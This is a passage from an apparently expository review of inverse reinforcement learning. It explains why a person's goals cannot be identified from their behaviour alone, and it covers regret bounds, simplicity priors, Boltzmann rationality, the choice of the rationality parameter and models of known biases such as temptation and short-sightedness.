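Watching the person in more kinds of situation may help, depending on where the ambiguity comes from. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two sources of ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Armstrong and Mindermann add a third.

Representational ambiguity concerns only the units of the reward. If four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best behaviour stays the same in every environment. The ambiguity is harmless, and a convention such as setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 removes it.

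Experimental ambiguity arises when the surroundings don't give rival goals a chance to produce different behaviour. If only one road home is open, the fact that somebody takes it tells us little about which shops they like. Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. Each observed policy yields a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and every new environment can rule out more candidates. If the learner can set up any rules for how actions lead from one state to another, a small number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as possible. (The exception is a reward that is the same everywhere, which the learner need not detect.)

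These experiments work because Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in all of them. The third kind of ambiguity appears when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Suppose we put the donut shop and the café side by side, and the person chooses donuts. If the person acts optimally, they prefer donuts. But someone who prefers the café and gives in when they see donuts would make the same choice. More experiments don't resolve this, because each one adds another entry to the policy, and the longer policy still has an indifferent, a greedy and an anti-rational explanation.

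More environments can still help if the observer restricts the planner. If we assume that food tempts the person only when it is in sight, we can ask them at noon to order that evening's dinner, and an order from the café would be evidence against a preference for donuts. Later identification results also rely on restrictions of this sort. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only a user's actions cannot identify certain fixed biases, however long the record, but that interventions can reveal them within a bounded number of rounds. The proof assumes a specific model of the bias. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify a reward up to a constant. This result also assumes how the agent chooses, and the experiments do not test that assumption.

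### The half-maximal regret bound

A learner who can't identify the goal might still hope to find a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. Regret measures the cost of not knowing. It is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus the total that the learner's policy earned. For every policy π that the learner might follow,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R).

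Under some reward function, the learner's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a learner whose reward signal may be false in arbitrary ways, by pairing each possible reward with its reverse. In the example of the ten dinners, any gain under the donut reward is an equal loss under the café reward, so a helper's regrets under the two goals always add up to ten. At least one of them is therefore five or more, which is half the worst possible regret of ten. A helper who flips a coin every night has an expected regret of exactly five under either goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that in a similar two-state example, no policy beats alternating between the states, which loses half of the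 attainable value.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit on inferring preferences from behaviour. It considers two possible worlds that would produce the same archive of a person's behaviour, but in which the person prefers different actions. A procedure that uses only the archive picks any given action with the same probability in both worlds. However large the archive is, the procedure's probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

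The bound concerns the worst case and not how likely that case is, so it doesn't show that attempts to infer goals will usually go this badly. If we have good reason to be 95% sure that the person prefers the café, ordering from the café every night has an expected regret of half a dinner out of ten. The theorem only rules out getting that 95% from behaviour alone. It also isn't an argument against copying a competent demonstrator, because regret compares the learner with perfection, not with the demonstrator.

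Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, since a signal that can be false in any way has no connection to the truth. They get some positive results by assuming that certain situations are free of corruption and that only a limited number of others are corrupt. But they also show that, even under strong simplifying assumptions, Bayesian learners that try to correct for the corruption can have nearly the maximum possible regret. One peer reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little novelty in moving the theorem from corrupted rewards to unknown planners, and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution (NeurIPS 2018 reviews).

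### Does simplicity help?

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually deal with this by choosing a simple one. A preference for simplicity also normally gets around "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method can succeed without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. They argue that the degenerate explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be.

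In the shortest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than one for the pair. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and whose planner picks the highest reward. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and these conversions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

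The length of the conversions depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the conversions never add more than c bits. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right pair, so that no degenerate pair would be shorter, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language excludes this. But this step of the argument seems sound, because the conversions are short in ordinary languages, where finding the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. A language that made the right pair short would need information about human goals built into it, and that information, rather than simplicity, would identify the right pair.

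A harder problem is that an explanation only slightly longer than the shortest may still get very little weight. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. If the right pair were the shortest, a degenerate pair 200 bits longer would get almost no weight. Simplicity therefore fails only if the right pair is longer than its degenerate rivals, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove.

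Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They expect such a pair to be long because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair contains no such detail. People's judgements of rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Anyone specifying a reasonable pair would have to choose whose judgement to follow. Finally, philosophers and economists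 have looked for a simple rule that extracts goals from behaviour and have not found one.

The reasonable pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, which every pair has to reproduce. The comparison therefore depends on how much complexity the reasonable pair adds to that of the policy. It adds some in the case of the dinners, because the rule about routes already predicts everything and a hidden preference for the café makes the description longer. Now suppose the same person also buys sweets at the till and opens every message that appears on their phone. A single statement that they give in to whatever is in front of them could replace many separate rules, and the shortest program for their behaviour as a whole might include it. A degenerate pair would then need that program plus the conversion, and would be longer than the reasonable pair.

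The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. One NeurIPS reviewer found a similar assumption in the submitted draft unjustified, but raised the paper's score after the authors explained it. Another objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

Even if the conjecture is false, a short program that predicts someone's behaviour might not show which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. A tendency to give in to food within sight could be modelled as a weakness in the planner or as an extra liking for such food in the reward. The two versions would be about equally long and would predict the same dinners, but only the first treats the donut evenings as mistakes. Christiano doubts that the brain cleanly separates goals from errors, and describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes.

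*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, points out that if two theories in physics make identical predictions in every case, we can use either of them. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a helper that acts on the wrong account will do the wrong thing.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which does not use the reward and so runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the reward of zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures that are indifferent in some situations and greedy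 in others.

One could instead look for a simple reward function on which the person's behaviour scores higher than any simple policy would. This excludes a reward of zero, on which every policy scores the same, and a reward for doing exactly what the person did, which is as complex as the behaviour itself. But this method assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

### Normative assumptions

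Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't establish them. People make them all the time. When somebody walks into a glass door, for example, observers assume it was a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet they often agree about which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such assumptions into a machine, though shared assumptions can be wrong.

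Asking the person still requires assumptions. If someone says they wish they had gone to the café, the remark is one more piece of behaviour, and an indifferent planner could produce it as easily as the dinners. The learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. Most of us would accept this, with exceptions for politeness and self-deception.

Looking inside the person's head would change the second premise, because the observer would then know more than the policy. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. Alice may want to win money, and judge from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites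 here, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's procedure, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob.

Knowing people's goals in some tasks also gives a learner information beyond behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that assumes professional tennis players want to win the game and infers their beliefs about their chances from their serves. A learner could study people's errors in such tasks and then allow for the same errors in tasks where the goals are unknown, but it would have to assume that people err in similar ways in both.

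Some economists question the first premise, that there is a definite reward to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural economists for treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences behind them. If there is no rational agent inside the person, the donut evenings may be neither what the person really wants nor a lapse from it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers, choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off. A later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, treats assigning preferences to people as a stance we take in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. This lets us keep talking about preferences without claiming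 to have found them in the head.

The assumptions can be weaker than perfect rationality. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept the impossibility result and divide the description of a decision-maker into a part the researcher fixes and a part estimated from the data. For example, one might fix what a doctor is trying to achieve and learn how biased the doctor's beliefs are. For the dinners, we could assume that the person wants to eat at the café and estimate how often temptation wins, which gives seven evenings in ten. Or we could assume that temptation plays no part and estimate how much the person likes donuts. We can get an estimate either way, but we can't learn from the data which of the two to fix, and Skalse and Abate prove that some wrong models of the demonstrator lead to badly wrong goals.

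## Demonstrators who err at random

The usual demonstrator model in IRL assumes that people err at random, but less often when a mistake would cost more. This is Boltzmann rationality. If option a has value R(a), a person picks it with probability

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ exp(β R(b)),

where the sum covers every option b, including a itself. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

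P(a) / P(b) = exp(β (R(a) − R(b))).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose soup is worth 1 more than salad. At β = 0 the person ignores value and picks each half the time. At β = 1 they pick soup 73% of the time, at β = 3 about 95%, and as β grows further their error rate approaches zero. When β is negative the person favours the worse option, and as β becomes more negative their behaviour approaches that of the anti-rational planner, who always picks the worst. Researchers normally assume β is positive.

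In the model, more serious mistakes are less likely, but real slips don't always follow this rule. People can mistype a digit in a bank transfer about as easily as in a shopping list.

### From single choices to whole paths

A demonstration usually contains many choices, and there are two common ways to extend the formula to them. One applies it at every step. It replaces R(a) with Q*(s, a), the total reward the person would collect by taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly from then on. Ramachandran and Amir used this version in 2007, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still treat it as the standard one. The other applies the formula once, to the whole path ξ and its total reward:

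P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)).

The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three equally good routes between two places. One route branches off at the start, while the other two share a first stretch and then split. The whole-path version gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step version divides the probability evenly at each fork, so the separate route gets one half and the others get a quarter each. If people used the three routes equally often, a learner using the step-by-step version with β = 1 would wrongly estimate that the separate route was worse by ln 2, or about 0.69.

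A "soft" value fixes the step-by-step version. It replaces the value of the best continuation with (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q), which is higher when there are more good continuations. At β = 1, this adds ln 2 to the value of the shared stretch, so the person takes it two times in three and each route again has a probability of one third. The fixed version also handles chance better than the original whole-path method. People choose their actions but not the random outcomes, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the whole-path method is biased towards risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain.

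### How the formula became standard

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the formula to the choice theory of Luce (1959). In economics, McFadden (1973) developed a version in which nobody makes mistakes. Each option has a value R(a) plus a random shock that only the chooser can see, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, an observer who can't see them will find that the choices have exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Rust (1987) extended this to sequences of choices.

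Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula differently, using a method now called maximum-entropy IRL. They describe each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that it adds no preferences beyond what the averages require. The solution is the whole-path formula, with β absorbed into the weights. To find the weights, the learner compares the average features its model predicts with the demonstrators' averages. If the demonstrators drive more motorway miles than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on motorways, and it repeats this process until the averages match.

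The experiment used 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the method's predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the step-by-step version and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The gain over the step-by-step version is small, and the test measures how well the model predicts routes, not whether it recovers what the drivers wanted.

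Older "margin" methods looked for a reward under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a clear margin. If a driver misses an exit, there may be no such reward. Under the Boltzmann model every path has some probability, so one mistake makes the true reward less likely but doesn't rule it out. When each action has only one possible outcome, an algorithm fitting the maximum-entropy model also can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The same formula covers other kinds of feedback. A comparison is a choice between two paths, and pressing an emergency stop is a choice among the moments when one could have pressed it.

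These accounts share a formula but disagree about what its randomness represents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* treats it as an inability to optimise, while McFadden and Rust treat it as real wants that the observer can't see. If McFadden and Rust are right about the ten dinners, a helper who always orders donuts leaves the person worse off by an average of 0.36 per evening at β = 1, compared with letting them choose.

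### Seven dinners against three

The Boltzmann model gives the donut example a definite answer. The best-fitting difference in value satisfies exp(β × difference) = 7/3, which gives

R(donuts) − R(café) = ln(7/3) / β.

At β = 1 the difference in reward is 0.85, the same as in the reward implied by fine-tuning, and at β = 2 it is 0.42. At β = 0.1 it is 8.5, because a very noisy person must have a strong preference for it to show in their choices. The dinners determine only the product of β and the difference. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets the noise level to 1 by convention and measures rewards in the resulting units.

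No positive β lets the learner infer that the person prefers the café. Random noise moves choices towards an even split but never past it, so whichever option the person picks more often must have the higher value. Temptation can make someone pick the worse option more than half the time, and a learner that suspects this can't represent it by assuming a noisier person. A negative β would reverse the inferred preference, but it would also imply that this person usually picks a stale donut over a fresh one.

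### Why a high guess is worse than a low one

The choice of β matters more when the learner has some idea of the scale of the reward. Suppose the person does like donuts, and the learner starts with two equally plausible candidates: donuts are worth 1 more than the café, or the two are worth the same. A 70% rate of donuts corresponds to β = 0.85. The odds after ten dinners depend on the β that the learner assumes:

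| Assumed β | Odds after ten dinners |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 to 1 that the person prefers donuts |
| 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 that the person prefers donuts |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 that the person is indifferent |
| 5 | 3,400 to 1 that the person is indifferent |

A learner that sets β too low still reaches the right answer, though with less confidence, while one that sets it too high becomes confident of the wrong answer. A donut evening can at most double the odds in favour of the donut reward, because an indifferent person would choose donuts half the time, but a café evening can lower those odds without limit. At β = 5, someone who preferred donuts would go to the café less than once in a hundred evenings, so three café evenings outweigh seven donut evenings.

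Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (AAAI 2023) that, in general, the probability the model gives to a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. By contrast, an optimal choice never favours a reward that is indifferent between the options over the true reward. They argue for a stronger claim, that a low β is harmless when the person never errs, because the true reward is then a best fit at any β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the formula, and the claim is not true in general. If donuts are slightly better than the café, a reward that makes them far better gives a donut dinner an even higher probability.

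### Estimating β from calibration tasks

Many studies set β to 1 or use one value for all kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues estimated it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave a simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The learner then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. The tasks involved moving around a small grid of coloured squares, with 1,000 candidate rewards.

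When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model, the estimated β worked almost as well as the true one, and it clearly beat β = 1 when the person was very noisy. Underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it. Bajgar and colleagues later found a similar pattern with their own method, which did best with little data when they deliberately assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one.

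Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three systematic errors. Estimating β helped with short-sighted people, who give too little weight to later rewards, and with people who attend mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for these optimists varied between rewards, so an estimate from the calibration tasks did not carry over well. Even where the estimate helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely, but almost every candidate reward fitted it about equally well.

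A lower β mostly makes the learner more cautious about biased behaviour, without correcting the direction of the bias. Suppose we knew that the person in the example wanted the café, by a difference of 1, and used the ten dinners to fit β. The best fit would be −0.85, or 0 if we rule out negative values. At β = 0 the learner would infer nothing from later dinners. That is safer than inferring a preference for donuts, but the learner still wouldn't detect the preference for the café.

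The study with real people had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the controls for the demonstrations were made slippery. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. A demonstration has many more possible options than a comparison, so a reliable person's demonstration can reveal more. But in the simulations, a very noisy person's demonstrations revealed less than their comparisons, even at the same β. A learner that overestimates β for demonstrations may therefore misinterpret them and also request them when comparisons would reveal more.

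The procedure depends on people pursuing an assigned goal about as reliably as their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this calibration may be difficult outside simple tasks.

### Letting β vary

People are more reliable in some situations than in others, and a β that varies can do something that a single β can't. Let β_d apply to the donut evenings and β_c to the café evenings. The best-fitting preference switches to the café when

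3 β_c > 7 β_d.

If we think temptation makes the donut evenings less than three sevenths as reliable as the café evenings, the three café dinners outweigh the seven donut dinners. But we can't tell from the dinners which evenings were unreliable. Someone who thinks the person went to the café only to avoid a detour would lower β_c instead and infer an even stronger preference for donuts.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes learning from data how a person's reliability varies between situations. The model gives each situation s its own reliability β(s), so the probability of a path depends on the sum of β(s) R(s) along it, where R(s) is the reward. This could account for errors that cluster in certain places, such as a driver's erratic moves in car parks. With demonstrations from only one person, however, the model cannot distinguish low reliability from low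 stakes, because behaviour depends only on the product of β(s) and R(s). Lerner therefore assumes several people who share a reward but differ in where they are unreliable.

Demonstrations from several people are still not enough to separate the reward from β without some restriction on β, because doubling the reward in one place and halving everyone's β there leaves every probability unchanged. Lerner restricts both the reward and β to weighted sums of the same features. In a small grid, the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents that followed the model exactly. Lerner planned tests on records of 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked but did not run them, so there is no evidence yet that the method works on human errors. An error that everyone makes in the same place and direction would still look like a preference.

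Other versions vary β by person, as in a baseline that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses, or by feature of the task, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The Boltzmann policy distribution also extends the model, letting a person's errors persist from one choice to the next.

### Lowering β where a bias is likely

Outside knowledge might show which choices are unreliable when the data can't. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge which choices probably reflect a known bias. They tested this on preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, rather than on demonstrations. One of their examples is the Linda problem, where people read about a politically active woman and tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable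 than "bank teller", although the first can't be more probable than the second.

For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. D depends on the answer the person chose, so a correct answer to a trick question keeps its full weight. But the two possible answers then have different values of β, so the formula no longer gives a consistent probability for the person's choice and is better understood as a way of weighting the evidence.

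The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues constructed preferences in which the biased answer won three times out of four, then trained a reward model on them and used it to fine-tune a language model. The fine-tuned model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. With a fixed β the figure was about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. As with the ten dinners, no fixed positive β reverses the result if most of the choices are biased in the same direction.

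The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. For four biases that it detected at close to chance level, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's ratings where they pointed the wrong way. The method can therefore remove systematic errors that someone has already described and a judge can detect. Biases that the judge shares or has not encountered would remain. The biased preferences were simulated, and real people's errors may be harder to detect.

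### Separate noise for plans and movements

A person can choose a sensible plan and carry it out clumsily. With a single β, a learner has to assume the same amount of noise in the choice of plan as in its execution. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) separates the two in a system that teaches robots using one to three demonstrations. The system represents intent as a short program that turns a scene into goals and constraints, such as "put the utensils in the pot, largest first". A vision-language model proposes candidate programs, and a motion planner scores how well each one explains the demonstration.

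The score uses two Boltzmann formulas:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β_plan × cost of the plan),

P(movement | plan) ∝ exp(−β_traj × cost of the movement).

The planner samples many ways of carrying out each plan, and the movement formula allows only those that satisfy the goal and its constraints. A plan has a low cost when many of its executions do, so a plan that works only with one lucky grasp scores badly. Suppose someone wobbles while putting a mug on a coaster. A low β_traj lets the learner ignore the wobble while β_plan stays high. If the person first pulls the coaster closer, even though they could have put the mug straight onto it, a high β_plan makes this extra step evidence that moving the coaster was part of the goal.

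In a two-dimensional simulation with human demonstrations, the full system succeeded on 59% of new scenes in the spatial tasks after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for a version without the planner's scores. With one demonstration, the figures were 30% and 19%. On a real robot arm, the full system recovered the intended program in three of four tasks, while the version without the scores recovered none. These results support scoring explanations by how rational they make the behaviour. They don't show how much of the gain comes from using two values of β instead of one, because the version used for comparison has no scoring step at all.

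The two layers can account for clumsy movements and occasional poor plans, but not for a plan that is wrong in the same way every time. If the demonstrator always pulls the coaster closer out of habit, the system may learn this as part of the task. It would also have trouble with someone who sets out for the café but changes plans on the way and goes to the donut shop, because the model assumes one plan from start to finish. It has to treat the walk towards the café as either a clumsy route to the donut shop or a deliberate part of the plan.

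## Demonstrators who err in known ways

Suppose a learner knows why people set out for the café and end up at the donut shop. It can write that reason into its demonstrator model. The model then expects donut evenings even from someone who prefers the café, so those evenings no longer count so heavily in favour of donuts. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using a model from psychology called hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d steps away counts for

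1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 after 31 days counts as $3.44 and beats $100 after 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Reinforcement learning usually assumes exponential discounting instead, in which every extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor. Someone who discounts exponentially never changes their mind in this way, because waiting shrinks both amounts in the same proportion.

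### Walkers who give in

In the simulations by Evans and colleagues, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be pleasant now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that donuts give 6 and then −4, while the café gives 2 and then 3. Without discounting, the café is better, with a total of 5 against 2. With k = 1, a walker eight steps from the donut shop and ten from the café values donuts at 6/9 − 4/10, or 0.27, and the café at 2/11 + 3/12, or 0.43, and so heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, with the café two steps further on, the walker values donuts at 6 − 4/2, or 4, and the café at 1.42, and so goes in for donuts.

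A naive walker doesn't expect to give in and takes the short route past the donut shop. A sophisticated walker does expect to give in, so they value the short route at only 0.27, the value of a donut dinner. A 14-step route to the café that avoids the donut shop is worth 0.32, so they take it.

To infer what a walker wants, the program uses this model to compute the probability of the observed walk under many combinations of what the walker likes, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are. It then applies Bayes' theorem. If someone heads for the café and turns in at the donut shop, the program infers that the walker either makes very noisy choices or is naive with a moderate preference for the café, because a walker with a much stronger preference would have kept going.

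The same calculation accounts for false beliefs. Suppose the noodle shop is closed, and someone takes a long route past it to the café. If they believed it was open, they probably wanted noodles and settled for the café. If they knew it was closed, their route is no evidence of whether they like noodles.

The three walks include a detour of the kind a sophisticated walker would take. Given these walks, the program assigns a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café, despite two donut dinners. This probability rises if the prior makes very noisy walkers less likely, because noise is the main rival explanation.

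Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. In one comparison, 120 people rated explanations after seeing two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the walk ended in donuts, and avoiding temptation highest when the walker took the detour. Another 71 people, without this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower without the background, because temptation produces these walks only for a narrow range of rewards. Finally, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. This is close to the program's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 points, so it is also compatible with an even split.

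Such agreement suggests that the program's assumptions about temptation are similar to those of the human judges. It can't show that the assumptions are true of real diners, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

### Ordering in the morning

The record of ten evenings contains no routes, but other evidence can play the same part. Suppose the person from that example also orders dinner in the morning on ten other days, and picks the café eight times. Assume that morning orders are free of temptation and that β = 1 at both times of day. Then the Boltzmann model gives

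morning: value of café − value of donuts = ln(8/2) = 1.39,

evening: temptation − 1.39 = ln(7/3) = 0.85.

Donuts are worth 1.39 less than the café, and temptation adds 2.23 to their appeal in the evening. A helper that accepts this should order from the café every night. As before, a different positive β shared by both times of day would only rescale these numbers. With only twenty dinners, the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.8 for the preference and 1.0 for the temptation.

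The assumption that morning orders are free of temptation is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the dinners can't confirm it. Perhaps the morning orders are the distorted ones, because the person orders what they think they ought to eat. In that case, donuts are worth 0.85 more than the café, and good intentions add 2.23 to the café's apparent value in the morning. This account fits all twenty dinners exactly as well as the original one, and a helper that accepts it should order donuts. Or perhaps the person wants different things at different times of day, and neither set of choices is a mistake.

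Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show why time inconsistency makes "better" ambiguous. Buying the membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefits are worth 30 a step after that. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home, a sophisticated one never buys it, and a "resolute" one sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function, and it doesn't determine whether a helper should send the person to the gym.

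Knowing exactly how someone discounts may not be enough to infer what they want. Suppose a person gives tomorrow's rewards half weight and chooses between a treat today and another tomorrow. If today's treat is worth 3 and tomorrow's is worth 2, today's is ahead by 3 − 1 = 2. If they are worth 6 and 8, today's is ahead by 6 − 4 = 2, so the Boltzmann model predicts identical behaviour. Yet a helper that gave both days equal weight would pick today's treat in the first case and tomorrow's in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, whenever the helper weighs the next step differently from the person. Offering the same choice a month ahead, when both treats have almost the same weight, would distinguish the two cases, and the morning orders do something similar.

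### Biases as changes to one equation

Temptation is only one of many known biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a range of them as changes to the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The value of situation s is the reward r for the best action plus the value of the situation s′ that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. The factor γ discounts the future. Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way:

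| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the person's planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error | Better actions are more likely but not certain |
| Probabilities P | Optimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | The likeliest outcome seems nearly certain |
| Reward r | Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains |
| Sum of present and future | Focus on peaks | Only the best single moment matters |
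| γ, or the number of steps considered | Short-sightedness | Later rewards count for little or nothing |

Nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward, so Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases in 20 small random decision problems, on a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes, and in a driving simulator. A learner then used the simulated behaviour to update its estimate of the reward.

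When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, with β = 10, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. The tests were scored by the average −log probability that the learner gave the true reward, so confident mistakes made the score much worse. In one example on the ice, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The learner assumes that they considered both and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

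With the correct model, the learner could do better than it did with a perfectly rational person. In the random problems, this happened at some strength of every bias except loss aversion. The driving test shows why. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars whatever the weight, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the weight from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to them, but overtakes by going off the road if it matters a lot. The three-step driver's behaviour provides about half the information needed to identify the weight, compared with 0.3% for the seven-step driver.

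Random error can be informative for a similar reason. If one option is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 3, a rational person always picks the better one. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 slips 27% of the time when the better option is worth 1 and 5% of the time when it is worth 3, so the frequency of slips shows the size of the difference. In practice this works only when slips are common enough to count. If the better option were worth 10, the person would slip about once in 22,000 choices.

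These gains depend on knowing the bias, though perhaps not precisely. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still beat one that assumed random error. So did a learner that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. But a real person has several biases at once, and someone has to identify them first or estimate them from tasks with known goals.

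### Habits

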